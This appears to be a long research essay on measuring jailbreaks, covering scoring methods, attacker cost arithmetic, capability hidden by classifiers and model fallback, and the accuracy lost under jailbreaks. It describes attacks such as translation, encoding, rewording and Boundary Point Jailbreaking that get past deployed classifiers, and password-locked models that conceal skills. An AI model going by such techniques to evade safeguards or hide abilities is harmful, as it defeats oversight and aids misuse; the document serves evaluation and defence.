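Scoring methods can give very different results, even for the same requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. The crudest method, keyword matching, counts a reply as a success if it contains no standard refusal phrase. By this measure, translating requests into less common languages was the most successful attack, working 96.0% of the time. When a language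 model checked whether the replies were specific and convincing, translation's success rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight.

The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models to find out why. In 31 of them, the model translated the request back into English instead of refusing or helping.

Keyword matching is a poor way to judge whether a jailbreak worked, but AI judges also give conflicting results. A classifier trained on human preferences found no successes for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while the language model that rejected most of the translations put the attack's success rate at 37.3%. The strictest of Franco's judges confirmed 20.0% of the replies it saw, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Franco's four-vote rule ranked Fable 5.1 as the least robust model, but requiring only one vote would have made Opus 4.8 look slightly less robust than Fable 5.1.

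The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one of their models, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed up to 25 replies per request for an attack that repeatedly rewords requests, and one reply for the fictional-scenario attack. The rewording attack succeeded 64% of the time, and the fictional-scenario attack 32%. When they limited both attacks to five replies, the rates were 16% and 66%. They had also cut the number of separate searches that the rewording attack could run, so the limit on replies doesn't explain the whole change. Franco counts an entire automated search, which involves many prompts, as one attempt, so his 5.0% for Fable 5 isn't the chance that a single prompt succeeds.

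Testers also have different levels of access. Some attack the model alone, others attack the finished product, and the AI Security Institute could read the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI publishes results for GPT-5.6 both with and without its full safeguards, and the two sets of figures measure different things.

Finally, a harmful-looking answer may be wrong or useless. The institute cautions that the compliance rates in its 40-fold comparison may not indicate risk, because they don't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Testers can check whether a jailbroken model completes a cybersecurity task, as OpenAI did with CyberGym, but they can't do the same with nerve agents.

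Nguyen and colleagues tested only 50 requests on models with seven or eight billion parameters, and they didn't repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary. Their percentages therefore aren't evidence of how easily Claude or ChatGPT can be jailbroken. The results do show that a success rate means little unless researchers also report how they obtained it.

### The arithmetic of trying again

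A low success rate offers less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect or predict the next. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If each jailbreak attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be about 39%.

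Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder than others. If one request in 50 works half the time and the other 49 never work, the average success rate is again 1%, but an attacker who picks one of the 50 at random and tries it 500 times has only about a 2% chance of success. Any success would almost always come in the first few attempts, so further attempts would help the attacker very little.

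Nguyen and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell these situations apart. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without changing the wording. No request succeeded when sent once, but after 100 attempts the stricter AI judge counted at least one success for half the requests. A rough check by hand found success for about 42% of them.

If every request were equally difficult, a 50% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a 0.7% chance per attempt, and at least one of 500 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. But if half the requests could never succeed, the rate would stay at 50% no matter how many more attempts were made. The experiment doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

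Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from each refusal, but this favours the attacker, who can improve the next attempt. The developer can learn too, and may block the technique before it works.

Bans change the sum further. OpenAI says it may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that repeatedly seek prohibited help. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *b* the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. If the attacker continues until one or the other happens, the chance of succeeding first is

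*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.05, this comes to about 17%, compared with near certainty for an attacker with unlimited attempts. But an attacker with ten accounts would have about an 84% chance of succeeding with at least one.

Repetition becomes much less practical when a task has many steps. OpenAI says that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each of 50 exchanges needed its own lucky attempt, the attacker in this example would make about 5,000 attempts and lose about 250 accounts. OpenAI describes the effort as growing exponentially with the number of exchanges. That would be true if one blocked request forced the attacker to start over. If the attacker could save their work and retry only the blocked step, the effort would grow in proportion to the number of steps, though it would still be large.

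### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

A universal jailbreak avoids most of this work because the attacker has to find it only once. FAR.AI's prices and the AI Security Institute's seven hours are for discovering a jailbreak. Someone who receives the finished technique needs far less time and money. The institute's researchers, for example, got their ten-minute result by finding a published attack and applying it. FAR.AI also reports that some of the components that worked in its tests came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

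Let *F* be the cost of finding a jailbreak, *c* the cost of using it once, and *n* the number of times people use it before it stops working. The average cost per use is

*F* / *n* + *c*.

If finding a jailbreak costs $14,000, the discovery cost per use is $140 over 100 uses and $1.40 over 10,000 uses. A high discovery cost therefore deters a lone attacker much more than a group that shares its methods.

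Developers can reduce *n* by fixing a jailbreak quickly. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. It also planned to keep running its own automated search for jailbreaks after launching GPT-5.6. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may be able to use it for longer, but has to do all the work of finding it.

Even imperfect safeguards can delay misuse. The AI Security Institute argues that strong protection on the most capable models delays when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare for new threats. The delay is temporary because the cost of building a model with any given capability has historically fallen quickly, and some of the developers who catch up may not protect their models as well.

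## How much capability does a restricted interface hide?

How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on how much capability the safeguards were blocking, which varies enormously between tasks. For ordinary programming, the public version of Claude Fable 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic reserves for trusted partners. For writing web browser exploits, the public gets at best a model that succeeds about a tenth as often. Some of the largest known gaps come from how the software around a model manages its memory, rather than from safety measures.

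### Four levels of capability

A model's score on a task depends on the conditions of the test. Four levels matter most:

- the shown level, which is what a typical user gets from the public product;
- the skilled-use level, which is what an expert gets from the same product, within its rules, through better prompts, permitted tools and repeated attempts;
- the helpful-only level, which is what the model does without training to refuse and without classifiers around it;
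- the full-elicitation level, which is what the model's parameters can produce with the best combination of prompting, tools, computing budget and further training.

Hidden capability is the difference between two of these levels, so anyone who gives a figure for it has to name both. Suppose a model finds 10% of the flaws in a test set for a typical user, 30% for an expert, 60% in its helpful-only version and 75% after full elicitation. The interface hides 50 points if we compare the typical user's result with the helpful-only version's, and 65 if we compare it with the result after full elicitation. An expert with a perfect jailbreak would gain only 30 points, from 30% to 60%, because the expert already does better than a typical user.

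In practice, scores don't always rise in this order. A laboratory that tests its helpful-only model with a bare prompt may get worse results than an expert gets from the finished product with a code interpreter. Full elicitation is the highest level by definition, but published figures are only lower bounds on it, because someone may later find a better method.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, included in Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the older Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts. The institute drew no strong conclusion from the failure, and said that letting the models generate more text would probably improve their results in its simulations.

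### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on ordinary work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, according to Anthropic (2026), so comparing them is a rare chance to see what safeguards hide. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, or to a newer Opus model once Anthropic has released one. Anthropic's main programming interface blocks flagged requests by default and gives a reason, but developers can turn on the fallback.

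Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same safety training, so Mythos 5 is not a helpful-only model. Without deployment safeguards, Mythos 5 gave harmless replies to 97.1% of harmful requests in Anthropic's tests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. Comparing the two models therefore measures the capability hidden by the classifiers, but not any hidden by the safety training.

On everyday tasks, the classifiers hide very little. The table gives scores from the system card, with Opus 4.8 for comparison.

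| Task | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80% | 80.3% | 69.2% |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Using office and web tools (Toolathlon) | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| Working in a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 84.3% | 88.0% | 82.7% |

Only the command-line test shows a noticeable gap. Safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts there, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. If the uninterrupted attempts went as well as Mythos 5's did on average, the interrupted ones must have scored about 70%, which is lower than Opus 4.8's own average:

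(84.3 − 0.791 × 88.0) / 0.209 ≈ 70.

The interrupted tasks may have been harder than the rest, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over half-finished work. Chance could also explain some of the difference.

These scores date from the launch in June 2026. Anthropic says the classifier it trained after Fable 5's suspension flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the gap on ordinary programming may have widened since.

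### Cybersecurity

Anthropic did not publish separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. The classifiers triggered so consistently in these tests that Anthropic treats Fable 5 as equivalent to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, for example, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The table therefore compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested with its safeguards off.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Gap in points |
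|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 78.1% | 83.8% | 5.7 |
| Finding a flaw unaided and using it to write to memory (OSS-Fuzz) | 18.2% | 32.4% | 14.2 |
| Stages completed in exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 40% | 78% | 38 |
| Writing a full exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 8.8% | 88.4% | 79.6 |

The gap is small for reproducing flaws and very large for turning them into working attacks. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned that into a complete exploit, whereas Mythos 5 usually did. The test left out some defences, including Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so Mythos 5's 88.4% is not its chance of breaking into an ordinary user's browser.

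Opus 4.8's scores only approximate the capability that Fable 5's users get. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, and at least the ExploitBench scores come from tests with all safeguards off, so a user without special permission may get less than the scores suggest. But users could also get more, because the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag an ExploitBench attempt, and Opus 4.8 might benefit from the work Fable 5 had already done.

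The capability a user sees also depends on how they reach the model. When Anthropic ran cyber tests with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, the model made no progress on any of the tests. The same request can therefore be refused through the API but get a competent answer from Opus 4.8 in the app.

### Biology and other subjects

At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones. How much capability this hides is hard to judge. On BioMysteryBench, a set of difficult data-analysis problems, Mythos 5 solved 83.9% of the problems that human experts had solved, and Opus 4.8 solved 80.4%. On the problems the experts had not solved, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%.

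Those gaps are modest, but other evidence points to a larger one. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. That rate doesn't show how much better the hypotheses were, and the scientists were judging their own employer's product. The classifiers also lowered Fable 5's score on a test of reading scientific figures by flagging images related to biology.

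The most important comparison for safety is the hardest to make. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably help a well-resourced team of experts develop a novel biological weapon faster and materially improve the team's chances of success. It based this judgement on several kinds of indirect evidence, and nobody can check it by having the model complete the real task.

For hate speech, harassment and most other harmful content, the two versions behave nearly identically, so Fable 5's extra classifiers hide almost no capability in these areas. Any hidden ability is suppressed by the safety training that both versions share. Measuring it would require a helpful-only version of the same model.

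### What a jailbreak can remove

Classifiers and refusals are only some of the reasons a product shows less than its model can do. A jailbreak changes the text the model receives, so it can remove only the limits that depend on that text.

| Limit | Can a jailbreak remove it? |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Yes |
| Classifiers | Yes, if the whole exchange gets past them |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Only by keeping the classifier from triggering |
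| System prompt | Often |
| Missing tools | No, though the user can sometimes do the missing step by hand |
| Limits on context and computing budget | No |
| Unskilled prompting | No |
| Knowledge the model never learned | No |

Fallback is an unusually strong limit because it changes which model the attacker is using. Once a request goes to Opus 4.8, even a perfect jailbreak can extract only what Opus 4.8 can do.

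In an internal Anthropic experiment, an automated attacker built on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 tried to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. It could use up to 400 turns, and could rewind or start again whenever a safeguard blocked it. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so failures mostly reflected the safeguards. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, the most capable of the three.

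A jailbreak may also expose only some of the hidden ability. The AI Security Institute's researchers took a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long one. These were interim results, and the institute was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model. The largest gap in the cybersecurity table comes from building complete exploits, which takes many steps of writing, running and correcting code, so answers to single questions would give an attacker much less than Mythos 5 gives a trusted partner.

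System prompts hide less capability, and some users can avoid them without a jailbreak. In the system prompt for its Claude app, Anthropic tells Fable 5 not to give specific doses or combinations of illegal drugs, even when the user says the aim is to reduce harm. Developers who use the programming interface write their own system prompts, so that instruction doesn't apply unless they add it. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and rated its behaviour as appropriate in 96% of them with the app's prompt and 58% without it, though the margins of error were wide.

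Some limits are invisible to users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that made the model less effective at developing frontier AI, without telling users when the safeguard was active. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within days, Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. A tester who ran into the original safeguard could easily have concluded that Fable 5 was not very good at the task, and an attacker would not have known there was a safeguard to jailbreak.

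### A large gap with no safety purpose

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. A model plays through a harness, software that sends it the game's state and carries out its moves. The score depends on how efficiently the model completes each level compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

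The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With this harness, a model keeps only the reasoning it writes down as notes while it plays. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

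The two headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Although no safeguard was involved, the gap at low effort is as large as the one between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on Firefox exploits. Astra also did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

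OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features turned on. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same pattern.

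ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already used both features. The public products were therefore better equipped than the model in the official test, and the benchmark hid more capability than the interface did. People who judge a model's danger from published scores could underestimate it if they assume that users get a less capable system than the one tested.

Readers can also easily mistake a change of harness for a change of model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW acknowledges having repeated. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still did much better than Sol on the same harness, but a good part of the reported jump came from using a different harness for Astra.

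### Getting more from a model without retraining it

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after training, such as better prompts, tools, and programs that run the model repeatedly and select its best answer. These techniques help with different tasks, so the researchers converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

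Let *P*(*C*) be the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*. Suppose a technique raises that model's performance to the level that ordinary training would reach with a larger amount, *C*′. The compute-equivalent gain is then

*C*′ / *C*.

A technique with a gain of 5 improves a model as much as training it with five times the computation would. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. When a technique required further training, that training typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

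Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. Inventors tend to test a technique on tasks that suit it, so the typical gain across tasks was probably smaller than the reported gain. The figures also describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their products, including step-by-step reasoning and web search, so users now get some of the benefit without special skill.

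In later results, gains from tools appear to remain large on some tasks and to have nearly disappeared on others. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with and without tools on several benchmarks. On one, the model wrote code to reproduce three-dimensional parts from pictures, and its average score rose from 0.379 to 0.650 when it could run the code and inspect the result. On a test of questions about charts, tools raised its score only from 71.6% to 72.9%. Using several copies of the model together raised its score on a difficult web-search test from 88.0% to 93.3%, but required generating much more text.

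In half of the ExploitBench attempts, the harness prompted Mythos 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised the average number of stages it completed only slightly, from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16.

Developers can underestimate their own models. Anthropic found that it had underreported Mythos Preview's ability to operate a computer because of a software bug and a limit on how much text the model could produce per turn. If a model's developer can miss such problems, a low score from an outside tester is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

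Anyone who pays for API access can add tools or combine several copies of a model, subject to the company's rules. The resulting gains in capability belong to the skilled-use level and require no jailbreak. An attacker who uses a jailbreak needs the same kind of skill and must also accept any loss of performance the jailbreak causes.

### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

A model may fail to show a dangerous ability because something suppresses it or because the model never had it, and the two cases can look identical from outside. Researchers can tell them apart by training the model a little further, which can uncover an existing skill but is rarely enough to teach a difficult new one.

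In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers therefore knew which abilities were hidden, and they tried to recover them without the password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden skill completely. It could also restore other locked skills, even those locked with a different password.

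The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples of good answers, only a way to score the model's attempts. This often worked, but less reliably. The lower reliability matters for the most advanced models, because people may be unable to write good examples of tasks the model does better than they do. The models in the experiment were small and had learned through straightforward training to hide their skills. A model that deliberately concealed an ability might be harder to test.

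These results show that a model can score poorly on a dangerous task while the skill remains intact in its parameters. Because ordinary chatbot users can't retrain the model, the results apply to the full-elicitation level and don't show what a jailbreak would recover.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a chosen subject, such as making pathogens more dangerous, so that it can no longer answer questions about it. To test whether the knowledge is gone, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the targeted facts, then asked about others that could not be worked out from the first set. Any correct answers beyond guesswork had to come from information still in the model. Retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

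Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed even less to recover most of the hazardous knowledge from models treated with a leading unlearning method. They trained the models on ten examples unrelated to it. The methods in both studies had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it, and safety training often hides knowledge in much the same way.

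Keeping the knowledge out of a model from the beginning is more reliable. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models did poorly on questions about the removed subject and showed no measurable loss of other abilities. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods.

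Filtering leaves an important gap because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a chatbot with a search tool might find that information itself. The experiment also used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the leading models may infer more of the missing information from related science. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens and lose little else, while offensive and defensive software skills are much harder to separate.

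Developers can also avoid teaching a skill in the later stages of training. Thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic did this to some extent with Opus 5, a July 2026 model that rivals Fable 5 on many practical tasks but is weaker at offensive cybersecurity. If so, even a perfect jailbreak of Opus 5 would not produce Mythos-level exploits. This is a commentator's interpretation, though, and further training might bring out more of what Opus 5 learned in pretraining.

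### Why there is no single number

An average over all of a product's users would be misleading. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, and it says that in those sessions Fable 5 performs essentially as well as Mythos 5. Suppose the gap in the other 5% were 80 points, about as large as the one for Firefox exploits. The average gap over all sessions would be only 4 points:

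0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 80 = 4.

That figure would reassure a typical customer, but a security official could learn almost nothing from it, because nearly all of an attacker's sessions would be among the 5%.

How large the capability gap looks also depends on the unit of measurement. Mythos 5 finds a flaw unaided and uses it to write to memory almost 1.8 times as often as Opus 4.8, though the lead looks more modest when expressed as 14.2 percentage points. Neither figure measures how much damage the additional exploits could do.

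The gap can also change without any change to the model. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the newest Opus model answers instead, so the gap shrinks whenever Anthropic releases a stronger Opus model. Anthropic can also change what it blocks, as it did in September 2026 with Fable 5.1, which allows some vulnerability discovery that was blocked in Fable 5. But Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so a great deal of offensive capability remains unavailable to the public.

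## Does a jailbroken model perform as well as an unrestricted one?

How well a jailbroken model performs depends mainly on the jailbreak and the model. Some jailbreaks leave performance almost unchanged, while others cut accuracy by more than nine-tenths. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. When the tax is high, the attacker gets a model that no longer refuses but often gives wrong answers. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft severity scale, which lowers a jailbreak's score if it takes an expert to tell the good outputs from the bad ones.

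### How researchers calculate the tax

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy.

Scores from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, provide an example. These Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning effort, a set of questions about planning gene-cloning experiments. It answered 97.0% correctly without a jailbreak and averaged 73.2% under 28 jailbreaks. The absolute loss was 23.8 percentage points, and the tax was

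(97.0 − 73.2) / 97.0 ≈ 24.5%.

The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 57.6% to 39.7% on the same questions. Its 17.9-point drop was smaller than Opus's, but it lost a larger share of its accuracy (31.1%). An attacker would care more about the final scores, and the jailbroken Opus still scored much higher than Haiku did without a jailbreak.

Multiple-choice tests make the jailbreak tax look smaller than it is, because random guessing among four options still scores about 25%. On biosecurity questions, Haiku's score fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a tax of 33%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing raises the tax to 47%.

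### Answers that only look useful

Many early researchers counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce one such result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). The attack translated requests into an uncommon language and had reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried it, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

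They responded with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests and a method for an AI judge to score the replies. They chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that people could check the replies easily. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A rambling non-answer therefore scores about as badly as a refusal. The researchers compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the jailbreaks' effectiveness by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01.

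A low score could mean that safety training was still limiting the model's answers or that the jailbreak had made the model less capable. To distinguish between these explanations, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks where safety training should not have caused refusals. They sent jailbroken versions of the forbidden requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and jailbroken versions of 171 harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

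StrongREJECT's judge rates whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is correct, and is instructed to give the higher score when in doubt. A confident but wrong answer could therefore score well. Nguyen and colleagues, who still used the method in October 2026, reproduce the judge's instructions.

### Testing with known answers

Judges of a jailbroken model's output often can't tell whether its instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and 1,000 school maths problems, plus some harder competition problems. They told some Llama 3.1 models in the system prompt to refuse questions on one of these subjects, and fine-tuned others to refuse them.

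For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on Anthropic's own safety training. They had another model rewrite the maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, without changing the arithmetic. The rewriting might have made the problems harder, so they also produced versions about harmless subjects such as unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the target model could solve in that form.

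The loss of accuracy varied widely among the eight attacks tested. Countermanding the ban in Llama's system prompt caused no loss, so the ban had hidden the model's ability without damaging it. Many-shot jailbreaking, described earlier, also caused little loss. Attacks that used one language model to rewrite requests for another did the most damage, reducing the target's accuracy on maths by up to 92%. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the problems, but jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

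In one problem about a drug smuggler's pay, a jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail and answered 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20. The model had solved the same problem when the cargo was harmless. A judge who didn't know the answer could easily have counted this as a successful jailbreak.

Nikolić and colleagues calculate the jailbreak tax only from questions that the model answers, so an attack with a low tax can still be of little use if the model rarely answers. Many-shot jailbreaking got Llama 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions when the system prompt banned the subject. The model's normal accuracy was 79.2%, so even with no tax the attacker would get correct answers to at most about 16% of the questions.

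Rewriting attacks did badly here but were among the best in Souly and colleagues' tests. The difference is probably partly due to the questions. A request for general advice can keep its meaning when reworded, but a maths problem may become unsolvable if one number changes. This can't fully explain the difference, because one rewriting attack still hurt performance even when Nikolić and colleagues told the attacking model not to change the core of the question.

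Researchers found no clear link between the jailbreak tax (the performance a model loses when jailbroken) and the jailbreak's success rate, the difficulty of the task or the size of the model. If size also had no clear effect in newer models, developers could expect the tax to keep providing some protection as their models improved.

### Anthropic's study of newer models

Zhu and colleagues published evidence against this in May 2026. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, either through Anthropic's bug bounty or from specialist organisations, and the rest from published research. Nineteen disguised the text in some form of code, and nine used other methods, such as role-play. The researchers tested the jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. They tested Opus 4.6 both normally and at maximum reasoning effort.

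A determined attacker would also try different ways of asking, so the researchers used ten prompting strategies, such as telling the model to criticise its own answer, and kept the best score for each combination of model, jailbreak and question set. They chose the baseline score the same way. No strategy gave the best score more than about a fifth of the time.

The average tax fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to about 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Jailbreaking lowered accuracy by 20.4 points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 points for Opus 4.6. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, average accuracy with one, and the resulting tax, with the question sets that benefit most from reasoning at the bottom.

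| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Tax | Opus 4.6, maximum effort | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| Gene cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
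| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |

Nearly two-thirds of Opus's average tax comes from the gene-cloning questions. Without them, it would be about 3.5%. That question set also seems very small. All the baseline scores are multiples of 1/33, which suggests 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

Jailbreaks generally reduce accuracy more on questions that require reasoning than on those that mostly require recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each question set depends on reasoning by comparing each model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy when it reasoned first. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on the biosecurity questions and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Jailbroken models lost an average of 12.0% of their accuracy on the biosecurity questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers call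 the pattern suggestive because they had only five question sets. It is also weaker for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, which lost a smaller share of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond than on virology.

### Why more capable models lose less

Much of the performance loss comes from having to decode a disguised question. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that success in decoding the question correlated strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. When attacks didn't use a code, the loss became small at a much lower level of model capability, and was typically less than 10% on every model above Haiku.

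Jailbreaks that added more text to the question also tended to reduce the model's performance more, even among attacks of the same general type. Once the researchers accounted for length, they found no measurable effect from how unusual the text looked. They suggest that interpreting a complicated prompt uses some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then accumulate, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

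This account may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models. A more capable model can decode a disguised question if its content is intact, but it can't recover a number that an attacker's rewriting has changed. Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks usually preserved the information needed to answer each question because they applied a fixed transformation to it.

### The cost of the strongest attack

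The average performance loss covers many jailbreaks that a real attacker couldn't use, because Anthropic's current classifiers block most of the 28. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on deployed classifiers. Under this attack, Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy at maximum effort. They think the loss is so small because the attack leaves the question unchanged.

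They also applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests and checked whether Anthropic's latest biology classifier blocked the exchange. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past it 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The closest competitor reached 84% on two of the three models tested, but those models lost 10% to 14% of their accuracy. Some complicated codes also evaded the classifier fairly often, but the model lost roughly a third of its accuracy.

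Zhu and colleagues compared 135 versions of Boundary Point Jailbreaking and found no sign that the versions better at fooling the classifier did more damage to the model's answers. The comparison gives developers no reason to expect that an attacker who improves a jailbreak against the classifier will get worse answers.

They conclude that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the model less capable. A developer who wants to claim such a reduction should first measure it for the specific model, jailbreak and task. This seems right even if their averages are somewhat off, because an attacker can choose the working jailbreak that reduces capability least.

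### From exam questions to real work

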